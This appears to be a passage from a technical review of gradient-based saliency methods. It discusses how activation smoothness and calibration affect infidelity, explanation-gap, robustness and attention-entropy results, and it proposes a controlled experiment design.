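
In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several values of the softplus parameter β. They added noise too weak to change the predictions much and measured the correlation between the saliency maps from before and after. The correlation rose as β fell. Accuracy was unaffected at β = 5 and 10 and slightly lower below 5. Their most robust network raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, but it combined softplus with weight decay and a direct penalty on curvature.

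Kokhlikyan and colleagues reported that replacing ReLU with softplus in an Inception network also lowered infidelity, the prediction error that excitation pullbacks reduced too. Its formula is:

infidelity = average over I of (I · Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here, I is a change subtracted from the input x, and Φ contains the attribution scores. The product I · Φ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual drop.

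Infidelity depends heavily on the size of the perturbation I. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, the gradient of 0.034 has an infidelity of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ when I = 0.03. The infidelity is 0.92 when I = 1, which removes the feature altogether. Measuring infidelity with small perturbations therefore gives a vanished gradient an almost perfect score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used slight random noise for the version of integrated gradients without the input multiplier. Lower infidelity there shows that the scores predict nearby outputs better, but it does not show that they recover contributions hidden by saturation.

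### Fine detail and the explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure both how grainy a saliency map is and how much faithfulness is lost by smoothing it. They treat the map as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and calculate its expected frequency, which is high for a grainy map. The explanation gap is the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient's map. They intend it to measure lost faithfulness, arguing that methods such as SmoothGrad effectively explain a smoother network than the real one.

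The table shows their results for a convolutional network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ReLU and with softplus at β = 0.9. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Frequency, softplus | Gap, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
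| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Softplus roughly halved the graininess of the plain gradient, leaving little for SmoothGrad to remove. This is good evidence that the activation function affects how noisy a map looks, but it says nothing about faithfulness in the sense of matching interventions, because the plain gradient's gap is zero by definition. The gap would be zero even for min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), where the gradient misses both contributions entirely. The gap also doesn't depend on position in the image, so moving the whole pattern to another corner would not increase it.

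The study also cannot show whether gradients vanished, because Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the gradient values with normalised ranks before computing frequencies. The result would be the same if every gradient value in a map were a million times smaller.

Softplus networks learned more slowly, so training stopped at a fixed validation accuracy, 60% on Imagenette. Without this cap, the smoother networks ended up less accurate and the trend in frequency was less clear. The cap makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it may hide the problem of interest, since saturation plausibly develops late in training, as the margins grow.

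Two of their other findings suggest that smoother or calibrated functions do not always give cleaner maps. In a vision transformer, GELU gave a slightly higher frequency than ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), the opposite of what their theory predicts. Batch normalisation, which is a form of calibration, generally made the gradients considerably grainier.

### Robustness and attention entropy

A later paper by part of the same group comes closer to isolating the activation function. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for the small change to an image that most alters the direction of its gradient without changing the prediction. The sensitivity is the size of the resulting change in direction, and it can reach about 2. They tested ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette.

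| Network | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy (%) | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Smoother function from the start | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 |
| Smoother function swapped in after training | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 |
| ReLU, higher learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |

Smoothing the activation function before training made the ResNet's explanations much more robust and lowered its accuracy by two points. Swapping the function after training made the explanations perfectly robust but reduced accuracy to chance level for ten classes, so explanations can evidently be stable because the network no longer distinguishes between classes.

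A higher learning rate achieved the same robustness as the smoother function without changing the activation function, apparently because it leads training to flatter solutions. The learning rate was also one of the settings to tune for the smoothed networks, so it may account for some of their gain.

Robustness is a poor guide to saturation. Bhusal and colleagues show that the maximum curvature of the activation function limits how much a single unit's gradient can change, but a saturated unit operates where the curvature is almost zero. For tanh at z = 4, lowering the scale from 1 to 0.25 makes the local derivative change about 15 times faster with z in absolute terms, but about five times more slowly relative to its own size. Calibration can therefore seem to harm or help robustness, depending on whether the measure normalises the map.

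Mehrpanah and colleagues also studied transformer maps that use attention weights as importance scores. They prove that the lower the attention entropy a layer can reach, the further an attacker can shift its attention weights. Entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and highest when it is spread evenly. In the two-key head with a lead of 8, the entropy is 0.003, and multiplying the scores by 0.25 raises it to 0.37, out of a possible 0.69. By this argument, a calibration that keeps attention scores small should make attention maps more robust. But perfectly even attention would be the most robust, and its map would not single out any token.

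Higher learning rates made gradients more robust, but they also lowered the entropy of softmax attention and made the attention maps less robust. Replacing softmax with unnormalised attention removed this conflict with some activation functions, including GELU, but not with others. Because the replacement removes both the normalisation and the exponential, it does not isolate the effect of softmax's flat regions.

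### A controlled comparison

Comparing heat maps from two trained networks cannot settle whether calibration improves explanations, because it may change what the network learns as well as how visible that is. Let E be the score an explanation gives a feature, and C the feature's true contribution, measured by intervening on the same network. Between the ordinary and the calibrated network:

change in E = change in (E − C) + change in C

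The difference E − C is the explanation's error, and the change in C is a change in what the network relies on. Suppose an ordinary network computes tanh(4x₁) + 0.1x₂, while its calibrated counterpart has learned tanh(x₁) + 0.6x₂. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives:

| Feature and network | Score E | Contribution C | Error E − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, ordinary | 0.005 | 0.999 | −0.994 |
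| x₁, calibrated | 0.420 | 0.762 | −0.342 |
| x₂, ordinary | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| x₂, calibrated | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

Both features score higher in the calibrated network. The explanation has improved for x₁, but it was already correct for x₂, whose score rose only because the network now uses x₂ more. The ranking is still wrong, even though no gradient has vanished.

Any two networks that compute the same function have identical input gradients, so keeping the function fixed and changing only the calibration does not avoid this problem for input gradients. Using discrete inputs does, as in Hao's hand-built LSTMs, because two networks can give the same answer for every valid string of symbols and still have different gradients between those inputs.

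A useful experiment on trained networks would use the same architecture, data and learning rate with and without calibration, and repeat each run from several random starts. A third group with a fixed scale and centre would separate the effect of learning those parameters from that of their starting values. The groups should reach similar accuracy after full training, without early stopping. For each network, the experimenter would report the retained derivative of every layer, the error E − C under intervention, and agreement with a ground truth built into the data, such as images in which only one of several objects determines the label. If the retained derivative rises and the error does not fall, calibration has improved only gradient survival.

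The interventions also need care, since the two networks may react differently to blanked-out inputs that neither saw in training. Work on calibrating predictions, rather than pre-activations, is useful here. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects a network's logits using pairs of predictions for intact inputs and inputs with parts removed. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) rescales the logits so that probabilities stay reliable on altered inputs, and finds that explanations based on such alterations then better match human judgement and locate objects better.

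Such an experiment need not take much compute. The small language model in SCALAR took five minutes or less to train on a machine with four workstation graphics cards, and each autoencoder took about half an hour.
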